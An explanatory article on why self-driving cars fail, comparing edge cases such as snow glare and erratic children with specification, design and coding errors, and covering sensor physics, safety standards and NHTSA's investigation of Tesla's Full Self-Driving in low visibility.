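# Edge cases and engineering errors in self-driving cars: snow glare, erratic children, and faults of specification, design and code

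## The kinds of failure and how they are ranked

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do the driving. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) when they do all of the driving under stated conditions, without a human driver. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), and each system has its own. *Practical Challenges to Deploying Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shladover, 2018) lists what an ODD covers: the type of road, the traffic and speed range, geographic boundaries, weather and light, supporting infrastructure, and the condition of lane markings and signs. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities.

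Self-driving cars fail for two broad reasons. Some failures come from rare situations on the road, such as sun glaring off fresh snow or a small child running out between parked cars. Engineers call these edge cases. The system must handle them, but it may not have been built or tested for them. The other failures come from the people who make the car, who may have required the wrong behaviour, combined sound parts badly, or written a program that does not do what it should. One well-known ranking treats edge cases as manageable and the makers' errors as much harder. Whether that is right depends on where a failure enters the system and on what "harder" means.

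### One drive through the system

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h on a winter afternoon. The sun is low, snow lies on the verge, and a child is standing at the kerb.

The first stage is sensing, in which cameras record light, lidar times the return of laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves. This stage passes on raw data in the form of pixels, points in space, and echoes. Glare can already damage the data at this stage. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that overexposed parts of an image lose detail, and includes snow among the causes of glare.

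Recognition turns the raw data into a description of the scene, including where the lanes are, which objects are present and how fast each one is moving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) writes this step as a function, ŝ: X → S, where X is the set of possible sensor and map data and S is the set of possible scene descriptions. The function can go wrong in four ways. It can miss an object, report a "ghost" that is not there, get the position or speed of a real object wrong, or get the meaning of a real object wrong, such as the colour of a traffic light.

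The description then goes to prediction, which estimates a likely path for each moving object over the next few seconds. The system may recognise the child at the kerb correctly and still predict its path wrongly. Noah Goodall (2014) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that the system also needs some way to tell whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road or is merely standing beside it.

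Planning uses the objects and their predicted paths to compute a path and a speed for the taxi. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Because each stage works on the output of the previous one, a failure often shows up in a later stage than the one where it began. If recognition wrongly classifies the road as empty, a planner that is working correctly will still plan to drive down it, and the crash will look to a bystander like a failure to brake.

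Not all of a self-driving car's software is written by hand. In slides by Foretellix (2025), a company that sells verification tools, AI makes up most of perception, prediction, planning and control, while a monitor and a backup system follow hand-written rules, mostly in C++. A bug in the C++ is a line that does not do what its author meant. The learned parts may contain no such line, which matters a good deal when comparing "coding bugs" with other kinds of failure.

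### Four claims that have to be true

The computer scientist John Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offers a way to sort these failures that does not depend on the stage where they appear. He distinguishes requirements, which describe the change a system should bring about in the world, from the specification, which describes how the system will do it. Confidence in a system then rests on four claims:

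1. The requirements match what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation meets the specification, given the assumptions.

Rushby calls a violation of any of them a fault. Checking the first two is validation (is this the right system?) and checking the last two is verification (did the makers build it right?).

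Rushby uses "specification" for a fairly late document, but a "specification error" in a car usually means that the required behaviour itself is wrong, missing or ambiguous. Such an error breaks claim 1. Glare and erratic children break claim 2. In a system design error, each part does what its makers asked but the parts together do not produce the required behaviour, which breaks claim 3. A coding bug breaks claim 4.

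Take the requirement "stop for a person in the road". Suppose the taxi, at 50 km/h, needs 20 metres to stop once the brakes bite, and its designers assume that the cameras will pick out a person 40 metres ahead. That leaves 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, for everything else. (The figures are only illustrative.)

| Claim that fails | Kind of failure | What happens on the street |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements match intent | Specification error | The written requirement covers people who stand or walk. A man has slipped on the ice and is lying in the lane. The taxi meets the requirement and hits him. |
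| 2. Assumptions match the world | Edge case or perception limit | In glare off the snow the cameras pick the man out at 15 metres, not 40. Or a child runs out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. |
| 3. Specification meets requirements | System design error | To avoid false alarms, recognition waits 0.8 seconds before it reports a person, and planning waits another 0.8 seconds before it brakes. Either delay alone would fit. Together they use up 22 metres. |
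| 4. Code meets specification | Coding bug | The specification sets the braking threshold at 40 metres. The program treats the number as feet, and the taxi brakes at 12 metres. |

Glare belongs under assumptions about the world, even though the camera is part of the car, because Rushby counts the components that an implementation depends on as parts of the world and wants their properties written down among the assumptions. One such property is how a camera behaves when it faces the sun.

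A real crash can involve more than one of the kinds of failure in the table. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company then running driverless cars in San Francisco, hit the back of an articulated bus. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the whole crash as a case of faulty software. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that located the bus correctly. The estimate rested on a false assumption about buses, and letting it override a correct measurement looks like a design error.

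The distinction between edge cases and engineering errors also depends partly on what the makers could have been expected to foresee. Rushby treats hazard analysis, the work of thinking up every failure and unforeseen circumstance that could matter, as an essential part of building a critical system. Carmakers already know about snow, so if one puts a car on winter roads without asking what low sun does to its cameras, the resulting crash is both an edge case and an engineering error.

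A University of York text on safe automated driving gives a list very close to Rushby's. Every kind of testing still leaves open whether the developers have understood the environment, derived a complete set of requirements, divided them correctly among the components, and covered them with suitable tests.

### Where the standards and older lists draw the line

The car industry has two safety standards that bear on all this, and neither splits failures into world and makers.

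ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused when a car's electrical or electronic systems do not work as specified. The standard separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. *Early Detection of Functional Corner Case Bugs*, a paper on chip design, gives a deteriorating memory cell as an example of a random failure and a bug from incorrect design as an example of a systematic one.

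ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm that arises even though nothing has malfunctioned. One source is a performance insufficiency, such as when the camera works as built but cannot pick out a man against bright snow. The other is an insufficiency of specification, such as when nobody required the car to brake for a man on the ground.

ISO 21448 covers snow glare and specification errors, while ISO 26262 covers coding bugs and worn-out memory cells. System design errors fall under ISO 26262 if the combined behaviour departs from a written system specification, and under ISO 21448 if the specification allowed it. The hard cases in the ranking come from both standards, so a company cannot separate them from the easy ones by giving each standard to a different safety team.

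Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, note that ISO 26262 also grades hazards partly by controllability, which is roughly how well the driver could still prevent harm when something fails. A driverless car has no driver to step in, so its hazards can't be given a lower grade on that basis.

Goodall's chapter cites an older list by the roboticists Fraichard and Kuffner, which gives four reasons for a collision: hardware failures, software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors. The list fits the pipeline quite well, since perceptual errors occur in sensing and recognition, and reasoning errors in prediction and planning. But it has no category for wrong requirements. If a taxi meets its requirements and still runs over a man on the ground, the fault is in the requirements rather than the taxi's reasoning. Scientific American uses only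 two categories, sensors that fail to detect something and situations that the software's developers did not plan for, which leaves out ordinary coding bugs. Different authors' counts of "software failures" are therefore hard to compare, as are their rankings.

### Who ranks them, and how

Shladover gave the sharpest ranking in 2014, when he went through a list of technical challenges at the Intelligent Transport Systems World Congress in Detroit. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Face Serious Roadblocks, Experts Say* reported that he called handling glare from fallen snow or the erratic behaviour of small children "potentially manageable". He considered other challenges "much harder", such as "system design errors, specification errors, coding bugs".

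The article gives the grades without Shladover's reasons, but his lecture slides, *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges* (2015), supply some. He held that suitable sensors and communications "are not vulnerable to weather problems", which implies that sensing needs better equipment. He was much more pessimistic about software, saying that no existing method can prove it safe for safety-critical uses or test every combination of inputs and their timing.

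However, the same slides also count obstacle detection in all weather among the unmet technical requirements, and list sensors that can tell harmless objects from dangerous ones among the breakthroughs needed. By 2018 Shladover was dividing the problems somewhat differently. Among faults within the car, he called component failures, computer hardware and operating-system glitches, and sensor calibration faults solvable "with a lot of hard work", but said system design errors, specification errors and coding bugs required "more fundamental breakthroughs". He listed small children under external hazards and glare off snow under environmental conditions, without grading the difficulty of either. He still included sensing that never misses a hazard among the breakthroughs needed. His slides consistently support the pessimistic half of the Detroit ranking, but support the optimistic half only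 in places.

His arithmetic shows why perception would not stay among the easier problems. By his figures, American traffic produced one fatal crash per 3.4 million vehicle-hours. If a car on a moderately busy highway meets one object per second, it meets about 12 billion objects in that time. If one missed object means one fatal crash, recognition has to succeed 99.99999999% of the time to match that rate. He remarked that 90% counted as very good in a fairly complex environment. The estimate is crude because it treats every miss as a death and allows one look per object, when a real system looks at the same pedestrian many times a second. Still, a problem that requires accuracy near that level is hard to call manageable unless there were ways around that requirement.

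Shladover names several precautions: limiting speed so that the sensors can distinguish objects better, stopping when in doubt, and keeping to a tightly constrained operational design domain (ODD). Each makes the service less useful, and a taxi that brakes for every paper bag is no use to anyone. A maker can still choose to accept that loss for snow glare, even by keeping the fleet in the depot on bright winter mornings. Nobody can knowingly make the same trade against a bug that nobody has found. This difference is probably the best argument for the ranking.

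*An Automated Highway System as the Platform* comes close to the ranking. The paper, which draws on work at PATH, the California research programme to which Shladover belonged, regards most control problems under normal conditions as solved or readily solvable. It names internal vehicle faults and adverse external situations as the major remaining challenges, but does not rank one above the other.

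Goodall writes that hardware failures "may be somewhat predictable and often gradual", whereas software failures are "unexpected and sudden" and may be riskier at high speed. This comparison does not rank software failures against hazards such as snow or children. Goodall is, if anything, less hopeful about the world outside the car than Shladover was in Detroit. Even a perfect car in ordinary traffic can enter what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, in which every possible movement ends in a crash. Designers can make such states less likely but cannot rule them out.

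Cummings does not support the whole ranking, although she is the author readers could most easily mistake for a supporter of it. In a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, she argued that automation has moved human error from the driver, at the end of the chain of events, to the people who write the code, at the beginning. She called coding errors "far harder to mitigate" than drivers' mistakes because they are latent, but she did not compare them with edge cases. In a later interview with Ian Krietzberg for the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, she said that "the bulk of the problems are happening at the perception layer" and named unexpected actions by other people as a second problem area. These statements are compatible, since the most frequent failures need not be the hardest to deal with, but together they do not imply that perception is the easy part.

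### Three meanings of "harder"

Much of the disagreement goes away once "harder" is split into harder to find, harder to fix and harder to prove absent.

Ranking failures by how hard they are to find mostly supports Shladover's order. Engineers know about low sun and can film it, whereas a latent bug stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Design errors may be even harder to find. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes bugs that arise from unforeseen interactions between components, appear only under specific conditions, and are very hard to catch with simulation and testing. Specification errors are also hard to find because testers often base their tests on the same requirements, so a missing requirement tends to mean a missing test. According to the summary in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Lutz's 1993 study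 traced safety-related software errors back to inadequate requirements, and other software errors more often to the design phase. Edge cases that nobody has thought of are an exception to the ranking, because they are as hidden as any bug.

Ranking the failures by how hard they are to fix nearly reverses the order. A bug in ordinary code, once found, often needs only a small repair, which a software update can carry to the whole fleet. A specification error takes longer because somebody has to decide what the car should do. No update can remove glare or make children predictable. Some unusual sights are easier to handle than others. In her talk with Krietzberg, Cummings called a juggler in the middle of a San Francisco intersection a "known unknown", which engineers can address by adding jugglers to the training images. But she said that researchers have no idea how to stop the rotating lights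 on fire engines and police cars from confusing computer vision. As a workaround, she suggests that the car pull over until the emergency vehicle has gone. Faults in the learned parts of the system are harder to rank, because there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* mentions a trained model that could identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached to them.

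Harder to prove absent is what Shladover seems mostly to have had in mind. His 2018 breakthroughs begin with methods to design, verify and validate safe software. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told the same Detroit panel that the technology to validate software systems this complex did not exist. Rushby gives the problem a simple form. The probability that a system fails on a given demand is

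pfd = p(F|f) × (1 − p(nf)),

where p(nf) is the probability that the system contains no fault at all, and p(F|f) is the probability that a faulty system fails on that demand. If only a rare input triggers a bug, p(F|f) is tiny, and a long run of clean driving tells engineers little about whether the bug is there.

Yet Rushby's scheme also provides the strongest objection to Shladover's order. Claims 3 and 4 relate documents to other documents, so formal reasoning can partly check them when the implementation is software. Claims 1 and 2 relate documents to people's intentions and to the world, which no program can fully check. DO-178C, the guidance on software for civil aircraft, covers only claims 3 and 4. By this measure, bugs in hand-written code are among the easier failures to check for, and snow glare is among the harder ones.

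Shladover would presumably answer that driving software is too big for such methods, since in 2015 he saw no efficient formal way to verify complicated software logic. The Berkeley engineers Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia are more hopeful. They believe formal methods will play an essential role in the safety of autonomous vehicles, though they too report open challenges. The learned parts pose a more basic problem than size, because they may have no written specification. Koopman and Wagner asked where the requirements for machine learning are, and called the training data itself safety-critical. Without a written specification, claim 4 can't be checked, because there is nothing to compare the program with. Where a specification does exist, the guarantee from formal methods holds for a given model, according to the University of York text. If that model leaves out low sun over snow, the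 proof does not cover a taxi driving in those conditions.

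## How glare and snow affect cameras, lidar and radar

Low sun over snow interferes with a camera in several ways at once, and the simplest is saturation. Each pixel in an image sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a limit. If a white van, the snowbank behind it and the sky above all reach that limit, they are recorded at the same maximum value, and software cannot recover the edges between them.

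How easily this happens depends on the sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest light it can record without saturating and the faintest it can tell from its own noise. Engineers state it in decibels:

DR = 20 × log₁₀(L_max / L_min)

So 60 dB means a thousand to one, and 120 dB a million to one.

On a bright winter day, sunlit snow might have a luminance of 20,000 candela per square metre, and a pedestrian's dark coat in the shade of a building about 50. These illustrative figures give a ratio of 400 to 1, or 52 dB, which an ordinary sensor can just about span. But if a linear image with 256 brightness levels puts the snow at the top level, the coat ends up less than one level above black. If the sun is also in the picture, at perhaps 100 million candela per square metre, its ratio to the coat is two million to one, or 126 dB, and part of the image has to saturate.

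Lens flare reduces contrast before the light reaches the pixels. Some sunlight bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and some scatters off dirt on the windscreen, and both cast a veil of extra light on parts of the sensor well away from the sun's image. Suppose the coat, at 50, stands in front of a wall at 150. The wall is three times as bright, which is ample contrast for a detector. If flare adds 1,000 to each, the values become 1,050 and 1,150, and the wall is less than 10% brighter than the coat.

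Cameras also need time to adapt to changes in brightness. Automatic exposure uses the brightness of previous frames to set the exposure of the next one, so when a car leaves a tunnel into bright snow, its camera records a few washed-out frames before it adjusts. If the exposure takes 0.3 seconds to settle, a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time.

Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs even in perfect light, and any paint still showing is white against white snow. The car can fall back on a stored map, but then it must locate itself to within a few tens of centimetres, and snowbanks change the shape of the landmarks it would use to do so.

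*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that compared some of these conditions. The researchers tested whether five widely used image-recognition models could recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. They mostly used a driving simulator, where they could control the weather, and checked the results qualitatively with a real test vehicle. For each frame, they averaged the five models' confidence that a stop sign was there and used the spread between the models as a rough measure of uncertainty. They counted the car as safe only if the average stayed above a threshold while the sign was still further away than the stopping distance. Fog and low sun hurt the models' performance most. Performance also got worse at greater distances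 and when bad weather was combined with a partly hidden sign.

The models were general-purpose and trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, so the size of their errors is probably a poor guide to how a commercial robotaxi would perform. The ranking of conditions is more useful, and it places low sun with fog among the worst, although most drivers meet low sun every week.

### Lidar and radar

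Lidar emits its own infrared pulses, so glare affects it much less than it affects cameras. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay of the echo, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. Sunlight also contains infrared, which raises the background level at the detector, and a low sun directly in line with the sensor can swamp a narrow strip of the scan while leaving the rest unaffected.

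Falling snow is the bigger problem for lidar. A flake close to the sensor can reflect enough of a laser pulse for the lidar to record a point in empty air. Echoes from very small objects weaken quickly with distance, so these false points cluster near the car, where a false obstacle is most likely to make it brake hard.

The snow takes light away from real objects too. For an object wider than the beam, the returning power follows roughly

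P ∝ ρ × e^(−2αr) / r²

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, r its distance, and α the share of light that the air removes per metre. The 2 is there because the pulse has to travel out and back. A common rule of thumb sets α at 3 divided by the visibility in metres. In snow heavy enough to cut visibility to 200 metres, α is 0.015, and the snow alone removes about 78% of the signal from an object 50 metres away and 95% at 100 metres. A dark coat, with its low reflectivity, drops out long before a white van does.

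Slush thrown up by a lorry can cover the window in front of the lidar in a second, and a frozen layer on the window can block whole sectors of the scan even when the air is clear.

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) present a way to map such losses around the car. They use the SOTIF standard's terms, in which a triggering condition is something in the scene, such as heavy rain, that exposes a performance limitation in the sensor. They put four lidars on the roof of a car, collected about 20,000 labelled examples, mostly on highways near Stuttgart, and divided the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres. For each cell they fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities on the links. In their diagram, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections,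 which in turn affect whether the lidar misses an object. The lidar missed fewer objects near the car than far from it, and slightly more in front and on the right than elsewhere. A carmaker could use such a map to decide how far to trust a lidar in given weather, but would need many winter drives to fill in the cells for snow.

Radar keeps working in conditions that degrade cameras and lidar. Car radars mostly use waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog, dust and dry snow with little loss, and sunlight has no practical effect on them. However, wet snow packed onto the radar's cover weakens the signal. Radar also measures speed directly, from the Doppler shift in the echo.

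Radar is poor at resolving fine detail. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is a little over 2 degrees, or a patch about 2 metres across at 50 metres. A child standing next to a parked van falls in the same patch as the van, and the van's echo is far stronger. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart places a point every 17 centimetres at that distance. Radar also cannot be used to read signs, traffic lights or road markings. It picks up echoes from bridges, manhole covers and overhead signs, so designers have often programmed the software to ignore stationary returns. This is a reasonable way to filter out those echoes, but it can also make the software ignore a stationary lorry.

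### Remedies, and what each one leaves over

High-dynamic-range imaging reduces saturation. The camera takes several exposures in quick succession, for example one long, one 16 times shorter and one 256 times shorter, and software combines them, taking each region from the exposure that recorded it best. Each factor of 16 adds 24 dB, so a 60 dB sensor reaches about 108 dB. Moving objects shift between exposures and can leave ghosts. Some sensors avoid this by having large and small light-collecting areas in every pixel. None of these methods removes flare, because the stray light mixes with the scene before the sensor records it. A lens hood, better coatings and a clean windscreen are more effective against flare.

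For lidar, the first remedy is to keep more than one echo per pulse. If part of a beam hits a flake and the rest goes on to hit a car, the last echo is usually the car. Software then filters out the false points that remain. One standard filter, dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), relies on the fact that snowflakes are scattered while solid surfaces return clusters of points. It goes through the scan like this:

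1. For each point, take its distance r from the sensor.
2. Set a search radius of β × r × α, where α is here the angle between neighbouring beams in radians and β is a margin, typically about 3. Close to the car, use a fixed minimum instead.
3. Count the other points within that radius.
4. If there are fewer than a set number, typically about 3, delete the point as snow.

The radius has to grow with distance because the beams fan out. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a wall lie 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A filter with a fixed radius of 10 centimetres would keep the near wall and delete the far one.

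In 2021, Akhil Kurup and Jeremy Bos of Michigan Technological University tested DROR on hand-labelled scans from severe winter weather. It removed roughly nine in ten of the snow points, but more than a quarter of the points it deleted were not snow. A small child 80 metres away may return only two or three points, which DROR would classify as snow. Later filters do better by adding the brightness of each echo or using a trained network, but with any filter, removing more snow risks removing people too.

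Sensor fusion combines measurements from the camera, lidar and radar so that one sensor can cover for another. In glare, for example, the camera might record a white smear where a man is walking, while the lidar returns a dozen points at 30 metres and the radar detects something moving at walking pace. The system aligns the three measurements in space and time, decides which belong to the same object, and weights them by the reliability of each sensor. If engineers tuned the weights in clear weather, the software will rely too much on the camera in glare, and the Cruise bus crash showed what can happen when a system overrules a sensor that is right. K-Radar, a Korean dataset of 35,000 frames, supports giving radar more weight in winter, since detection with a newer, more detailed type of radar held up better in sleet and heavy snow than detection with lidar. Multiple sensors provide less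 protection when they don't fail independently, and a snowstorm affects all of them at once.

Robotaxis carry small wipers, jets of air and washer fluid, and heating elements behind the sensor windows. These are important for clearing slush off the windows, but they don't help with snow in the air.

Training on winter data aims to improve recognition directly. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset contains about 7,000 annotated lidar frames from winter driving around Waterloo, Ontario. The Boreas dataset covers more than 350 kilometres of driving on a repeated route in Toronto over a year, so researchers can compare the same street with and without snow. A detector trained on examples of half-buried cars and people in thick hoods should recognise them better. But Vassilev and colleagues are not very hopeful that training can be a complete answer. They say the only known approach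 to unfamiliar situations is to use large amounts of data covering every possible road condition, but collecting and labelling that much data is in principle very hard. Synthetic images are cheaper, but they can make performance on real roads worse.

That leaves slowing down. Vassilev and colleagues use a simple formula for stopping distance in metres:

sd = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, they get 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Packed snow is about as slippery as their wet road. Turned round, the formula gives the highest speed at which a car can still stop within the distance its sensors cover:

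| Distance at which the sensors pick out a person | Dry road (f = 0.75) | Packed snow (f = 0.25) | Ice (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 83 km/h | 53 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 30 m | 53 km/h | 35 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h | 23 km/h | 16 km/h |

The taxi in the earlier example detected the man in glare at 15 metres. On packed snow it could have stopped in time from 23 km/h, but it was travelling at 50 km/h. Slowing down is therefore a remedy for snow and glare with any type of sensor, provided the car can determine the sensors' current range. Driving at 23 km/h in 50 km/h traffic has its own dangers, as does stopping on a snowy motorway.

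### Where driverless cars drive in snow

Companies have little commercial experience of driverless cars in snow, because they started where the weather was good. Waymo built up its service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which get little or no snow, so its very large mileage there provides almost no evidence about winter driving. In 2025 it announced preparations for Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis, which have cold, snowy winters. For these cities it has a sixth-generation vehicle, designed with winter weather in mind, that carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless cars in Beijing, where winters are cold but dry and snow falls on only a few days a year.

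A company can offer service in a snowy city and still suspend its fleet during every storm, so operating in Denver is weak evidence that its cars can drive in snow. Better evidence would be the share of snowy hours in which the cars carried passengers and the crash rate in those hours.

Storms are easier to handle than glare because they are forecast hours ahead, which leaves time to suspend service. Glare can appear when the car turns a corner, and the car itself must then detect that a sensor is no longer useful.

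### How a car can tell that it is blinded

A camera that fails in glare keeps sending images, and a detector that finds no pedestrian in a washed-out image produces the same output as one that finds no pedestrian on an empty road. Engineers therefore add a separate check on data quality. It can count saturated pixels, measure contrast and fine detail, or look for expected objects, such as a sign that the map places 40 metres ahead. A second type of sensor makes this check much easier, because if the radar tracks a car in front and the camera finds nothing, something is wrong with one of them.

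The check has a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If it ran once a second and wrongly reported a degraded camera once in 10,000 checks, the driver would get a false warning about every three hours of driving and would soon learn to ignore it. If the engineers raise the threshold to reduce false warnings, the check misses more of the real cases.

The right response to a detection depends on who is driving. A driverless taxi has to slow down or stop by itself, while a driver-assistance system can hand over to the human if it warns them early enough to react. Vassilev and colleagues give typical human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 61 metres before a driver who takes 2 seconds to react touches the brake.

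### The bright sky in Florida

People have blamed Tesla crashes on bright light for a decade, which makes the company's cars an obvious test of whether glare is manageable. On 7 May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove at 74 mph into the side of an articulated lorry turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver died. Tesla said that neither he nor Autopilot had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", and many later accounts have attributed the crash to the sun dazzling a camera.

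The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reached a different conclusion in 2017. It said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long stretches and use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The system did not identify the lorry crossing the car's path, and the NTSB found that it was not designed to. The weather was clear, and the car was heading east in the late afternoon, so the sun was behind it.

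Bright paint against a bright sky may still have made detection harder for the camera. The car also had a forward radar, which a bright sky does not affect, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that the radar filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid braking unnecessarily. According to the NTSB, better light would not have saved the driver, because nobody had required the system to handle crossing traffic. That makes the failure much closer to a gap in the specification than to an edge case.

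### The investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The current case is much more plausibly about glare. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a later and more capable Tesla system that steers, brakes and navigates on ordinary streets but still needs a human driver to supervise it, so it is not an ADS. From mid-2021 Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of that change, it built what the regulator NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to identify when the cameras can no longer work properly.

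On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* after finding four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 the agency began an engineering analysis, the next stage of its investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raised the number of vehicles to 3,203,754 and crashes to nine, and listed six more recent incidents that might be related. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never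 detected it.

NHTSA's allegation against Tesla became much narrower between the two stages of the investigation. In 2024 the agency alleged a failure of the "system engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover almost anything the car did wrong. By 2026 it alleged that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver. Read literally, the alleged fault is that Tesla's cars may not detect when sunlight has blinded their cameras, or may not warn the driver in time, rather than the blinding itself.

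In terms of Rushby's four claims, glare breaks an assumption about the world. But Tesla had foreseen that this assumption would sometimes fail, and had built a detector for when it did. If the detector doesn't work well enough, the case looks more like an engineering error. NHTSA has not said what kind. The required warning time may have been too short, the threshold may be set wrong, or the detector may have been trained on too few examples of glare.

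The agency's questions suggest that it is considering all of these. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system took to recognise an obstruction once it came into view, how long it then took to alert the driver, and how long passed between the alert and disengagement. It requested the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detector, and the size of the training data for fog, glare and dust. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and how many more real obstructions the system missed as a result. Another question was about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a decent reason for this, such as drivers tiring of false alarms, but it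 is odd to make a warning less noticeable in a system accused of failing to warn drivers.

NHTSA asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, compared with clear conditions. It also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's contents are not public. The title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla believed, because it could be ironic or refer to one narrow scenario. The better argument for a second sensor is that, without one, the car has to judge whether a camera image is reliable from that image alone.

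Tesla's reply is that it has improved the cameras. It began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Judging by its name, the technique uses software that works on raw sensor readings instead of a processed image. That could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards, but it could not recover detail from a saturated pixel, and fog and dust would still block the view.

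NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asked whether Tesla's publicity was accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to watch more closely when glare suddenly appears.

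The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles show that the failure happens on real roads in ordinary conditions, but they can't be used to calculate how often. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. No one has published how many miles FSD drives in glare, either.

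How manageable glare is also depends on the car. A driverless taxi with radar and lidar, a restricted area and permission to stop has several ways to cope when glare blinds a camera. A camera-only system that anyone can switch on in any weather depends on its degradation detector and on a driver who reacts in time, and that combination failed in the nine crashes. Glare is unavoidable for both, and most of the difference in how they handle it comes from their makers' decisions.

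The investigation has not reached a finding. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes, but it does not always end in one. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, alert design and reducing false detections. In mid-October, after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the visibility investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was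 on or that poor visibility played any part.

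## Why small children are hard to predict, and what speed and braking can do

A child can be hard for a driverless car to avoid even on a clear, dry day when every sensor works. Children are small, which makes them harder for the software to recognise, and they change speed and direction suddenly, which makes their paths hard to predict. Better detectors and prediction models help with these problems. A child behind a parked car is harder still to avoid, because the software has nothing to recognise or predict until the child is almost in the road. Whether the car can avoid a hidden child therefore depends mostly on its speed and its brakes.

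### Detecting a small body

For a simple camera, the height of a person in the image is

h = f × H / d

where H is the person's real height, d the distance, and f the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres standing 40 metres away is 44 pixels tall, and a child of 1.1 metres is 28. The child reaches 44 pixels only at 25 metres. If a detector needs that many pixels, a car at 30 mph gets about 1.1 seconds' less warning of the child than of the adult.

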